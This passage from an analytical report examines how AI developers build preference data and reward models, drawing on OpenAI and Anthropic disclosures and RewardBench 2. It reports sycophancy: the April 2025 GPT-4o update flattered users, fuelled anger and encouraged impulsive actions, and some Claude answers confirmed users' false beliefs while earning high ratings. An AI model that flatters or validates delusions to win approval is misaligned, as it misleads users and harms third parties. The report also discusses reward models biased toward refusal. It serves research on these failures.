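A classifier that wrongly flags one safe message in 1,000 would therefore report about 11 times the true rate. A developer who knows the false-alarm rate can subtract its effect, but measuring a false-alarm rate of 0.01 per cent to within half its value takes about 150,000 hand-checked safe messages. OpenAI acknowledges this problem and compares it to testing for a rare disease, where an accurate test can still flag more healthy people than sick ones. Its announcement gives no recall or false-alarm figures, so readers can't correct the published rates.

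Sharma and colleagues checked their classifier against human ratings, and over 95 per cent of its ratings were within one level of the human ones. But the scale has only four levels (none, mild, moderate and severe), so a moderate conversation rated as severe counts as agreement. According to Anthropic's own summary of the study, about one conversation in 245 had moderate potential to distort beliefs, and one in 1,300 had severe potential. If the classifier rated one moderate conversation in 20 as severe, those errors would make up over a quarter of the severe cases. The first screening step also discarded about 10 per cent of the conversations it should have kept, which would lower the counts.

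A correct flag also doesn't always mean that someone is in danger. Anthropic's detector for suicide and self-harm is also meant to flag some fiction and messages from users who want to help somebody else. These conversations need different answers, so a developer who added every flagged message to a target set as a crisis would teach the reward model to give high scores to answers that treat a worried friend as the person in crisis.

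Expert labels are still uncertain. Clinicians who rated ChatGPT's answers for OpenAI agreed with one another 71 to 77 per cent of the time about whether an answer was desirable. This disagreement matters most when a dataset has only one or two examples of the kind they rated.

To test these cases, OpenAI uses ordinary traffic and also builds sets of difficult conversations, chosen because its models are likely to handle them badly. On over 1,000 such conversations about psychosis, mania and similar problems, the August 2025 version of GPT-5 gave a fully compliant answer 27 per cent of the time and the October version 92 per cent. OpenAI warns that error rates on these tests don't represent ordinary traffic, so the August version's 73 per cent failure rate is not an estimate of how often it failed users. OpenAI estimates that, in ordinary traffic, the update reduced the rate of non-compliant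 answers in challenging mental-health conversations by 65 per cent.

Anthropic's results show how much the design of such a test matters. Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6 per cent of single messages that clearly indicated a risk of suicide or self-harm, but in only 86 per cent of longer conversations on these subjects. Many preference pairs contain one prompt and two answers, and a developer who selects only such pairs will miss problems that develop over a long conversation. The model refused 0.075 per cent of Anthropic's harmless test requests on the same subjects, such as questions about suicide prevention research.

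### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, is the best-documented case of user feedback contributing to worse behaviour. The company finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and recent data. OpenAI believes that these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. It also believes that user ratings probably amplified the shift because they can favour agreeable answers.

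A simple calculation shows how one signal can outweigh another. Suppose the primary signal scores a frank answer one point above a flattering one, while user ratings score the flattering answer three points higher. If ratings make up a share s of the total reward, the frank answer leads by

(1 − s) × 1 − s × 3 = 1 − 4s.

The flattering answer wins as soon as ratings make up more than a quarter of the reward. OpenAI has not published the actual weights.

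OpenAI's standard evaluations before release showed no cause for concern, but none of the evaluations it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. In a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI trusted the favourable numbers and released it.

By Sunday 27 April, early usage and feedback had shown that something was wrong. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. It then committed to adding sycophancy tests to its release process, treating behaviour and personality problems as grounds for blocking a release, and giving more weight to expert testers. It also planned a trial phase for volunteers. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term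 feedback and would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

This case doesn't test a matching algorithm. OpenAI changed several things at once and published no comparison that isolates the effect of the user ratings. More importantly, the ratings were a new source of judgements, whereas matching methods keep the existing labels. A developer who matched ChatGPT's prompts perfectly but had experts label the answers might have avoided the problem. Collecting the ratings from a perfectly representative sample of users might not have reduced it at all.

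The user trial involved real people making their own requests, so its prompts were much closer to deployment than those of most target sets. It still missed the problem because it measured whether users liked the answers. If a developer labels a target set by user approval, influence scores will be higher for training pairs that teach the reward model to reward approval-seeking answers.

Sharma and colleagues found the same tension in Claude's user feedback. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distorting beliefs, values or actions received more thumbs-up ratings than average. They also tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to score helpful, honest and harmless answers highly, and it sometimes gave the higher score to the response with more potential for harm.

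Waiting before asking for a rating would solve only part of the problem. Anthropic reports that ratings fell below average when users appeared to have acted on Claude's advice about values or decisions, for example by sending a message Claude had drafted. But users who had adopted false beliefs and acted on them kept giving favourable ratings, so a developer who counts only long-term satisfaction would still reward the assistant for confirming a delusion.

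### What the companies disclose about training data

OpenAI has confirmed that it has used production feedback as a reward signal. Anthropic wrote in December 2025 that it rewards Claude using both human preference data and data generated from Anthropic's ideas about Claude's character. It also takes older conversations that users shared through the feedback button and has a new model continue them from the middle. Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 91 per cent of those about suicide, self-harm and mental health struggles, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 4.1.

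In 2026, Anthropic described the personal-guidance data it used to train Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview. Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 when giving guidance on relationships, and it improved in other areas too. This suggests that data aimed at a known weakness can help, though Opus 4.6 and 4.7 differ in many other ways that could also explain the improvement.

OpenAI has published accounts of the GPT-4o update and of its work on sensitive conversations, and Anthropic published a post in December 2025. None of these explains how the company chooses or weights preference pairs, or whether it compares them with a sample of usage, so they provide no evidence about how well distribution matching works in a deployed assistant.

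### Who is missing from usage data

Most users never rate an answer. Anthropic warns that those who do may be unrepresentative, and that they probably report unusually good and bad conversations more often. Suppose 5 per cent of conversations are harmful but pleasing, and users rate 10 per cent of those and 2 per cent of the rest. The harmful ones then make up about 21 per cent of the rated conversations. A developer who knew these rating probabilities could correct for them with importance weights, but weighting cannot account for people who never rate anything.

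The usage data that companies share also leaves out some customers. Anthropic's pilot giving outside researchers usage data from April and May 2026 excluded Team, Enterprise and API customers. Its sample from the coding tool Claude Code covered only consumers who had agreed to share their data for training. The figures in OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) cover only individual plans. A target set drawn from such data would contain no examples from a hospital or bank that uses the same model through a business contract.

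Some people are missing from conversation data because of a service's rules. Anthropic requires Claude's users to be adults and disables accounts it confirms belong to minors, so teenagers who use Claude have a reason to hide their age. OpenAI admits teenagers but didn't release its first report on their use until 2026 (Chakarian, *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents*, 2026). People who tried an assistant and gave up, or who can't afford it or read its responses, leave few or no conversations to sample.

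Third parties don't get to rate the answers that affect them. *15% of ChatGPT Chats Seek Life Advice, Internal OpenAI Document Reveals* (Faisal, 2026) relays a *New York Times* report that about 15 per cent of ChatGPT conversations ask for life advice, nearly half of them about relationships and other interpersonal problems. So in roughly one conversation in 14, the answer may affect a partner, relative or colleague who never sees it. Sharma and colleagues found that Claude's most common potential distortions of reality concerned other people's states of mind, such as a confident statement that somebody's partner is a narcissist, which the user may rate highly.

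Future users are missing too, and usage changes quickly. Rijo (2026) reports in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* that practical advice has become the largest category, at 28.1 per cent. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI披露ChatGPT全球10亿用户画像* (2026), a Chinese news report on OpenAI's figures, the share of messages from people aged 35 and over rose by five percentage points in a year, and by over ten points in France and the Czech Republic.

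Changes in large categories like these are easy to correct by weighting. A developer with a pool from July 2024 would give writing prompts a weight of 0.21 / 0.34 = 0.62 and everything else a weight of 0.79 / 0.66 = 1.20. The effective sample size would fall by only 7 per cent. But weighting can't supply prompts about features that didn't exist when the developer built the pool, or the judgements of people who hadn't yet joined.

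Usage data from another company's assistant may be a poor substitute for a developer's own. Software development accounts for about 40 per cent of the Claude conversations that Sharma and colleagues studied, while Rijo puts coding help at 4.6 per cent of ChatGPT requests. The two companies define their categories differently, but that probably doesn't explain most of the ninefold gap.

### How an assistant changes its own later data

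A deployed assistant affects who keeps using it and what they ask. Suppose 60 per cent of users want an agreeable assistant and 40 per cent want a frank one. The developer releases an agreeable version, and each month 10 per cent of the remaining users who want frankness leave. After six months, that group has shrunk from 40 to about 21 of every 100 original users. In a new random sample of users, about 74 per cent would want an agreeable assistant, although nobody has changed their mind. If the developer matches the next reward model to that sample, the assistant becomes more agreeable and more of the users who want frankness may leave.

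The same process can make dangerous cases look rare. If an assistant answers questions about self-harm badly or refuses them curtly, people may stop asking. The measured rate of these questions would fall while the need for good answers stayed the same, and a dataset matched to that rate would contain even fewer examples.

Good performance can also increase risk. OpenAI noted after the GPT-4o episode that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more often than they had a year earlier. Sharma and colleagues found that potentially harmful conversations became more common in Claude's feedback data between late 2024 and late 2025, but they could not identify the cause. Users may have grown more trusting, or different people may have begun to send feedback. More capable models may also have given users fewer ordinary failures to report, which would make potentially harmful conversations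 a larger share of the feedback.

Developers can limit this problem by recording which version of the model wrote each answer, keeping older target sets for comparison, and surveying people who have stopped using the assistant. None of these steps reveals what users would have asked a better assistant, so developers also need test prompts that don't come from usage logs.

### Real and purpose-built prompts in RewardBench 2

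*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) takes about 70 per cent of its 1,865 prompts from previously unreleased conversations in WildChat, a collection of chats that users agreed to share. Its 450 safety prompts come from CoCoNot, a dataset about when a model should decline a request. The researchers wrote another 102 prompts with questions that have several correct answers.

Outside that last group, each prompt has one correct answer and three wrong ones. The total score is the unweighted average of six domain scores, so safety counts for one sixth of it. If dangerous requests make up one in 10,000 messages in deployment, the benchmark gives them over 1,600 times the weight their frequency would. This weighting reflects a judgement about importance rather than an attempt to match use, and it makes a loss of safety visible. If safety accuracy fell by eight points, the total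 would fall by 1.3 points, whereas an average weighted by frequency would fall by 0.0008 points.

Even so, the total can hide a large drop in safety. A selection method that raised the other five domains by two points each and lowered safety by eight would still improve the total by 0.3. Comparisons of selection methods on this benchmark should therefore report the safety score separately. With 450 prompts and accuracy near 90 per cent, the safety score has a margin of error of about three points, so small differences in it mean little.

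A reward model that always favoured refusal would get a perfect safety score, because each safety prompt comes with one response that declines the request and three that comply. The rise from 8.9 to 46.2 per cent in the relabelling experiment therefore shows that Movva and colleagues removed much of Arena's bias against refusals, but not whether the new model can tell dangerous requests from harmless ones that sound similar. The new model also remains far behind the leading ones, several of which score over 95 per cent. Malik and colleagues were deliberately cautious about subjects on which users may disagree, so the benchmark is also poorly suited to measuring the changes in contested values that a selection method could cause.

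The real prompts are also not a random sample of use. Malik and colleagues filtered them for quality and subject, and reduced about 3,000 candidates to the final set partly by hand. They wanted prompts not already used in other tests of reward models, rather than a proportional sample of everyday requests.

Across 113 reward models, the total score had a correlation of 0.87 with performance in best-of-n sampling. It was a much weaker guide to policy training with PPO across 17 reward models. Policies did significantly worse when the reward model and the policy came from different lineages, even if both descended from the same Llama base model. They also did worse when the reward model had trained on prompts from a different source than the policy's training prompts. Some high-scoring reward models barely improved the policy.

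The result for prompts is modest evidence for matching, although the two sources of preference data also differed in their answers and labels. It also means a benchmark score can't replace a training run, so a developer comparing two selection methods would have to train a policy against each resulting reward model, using the prompts intended for the real assistant.
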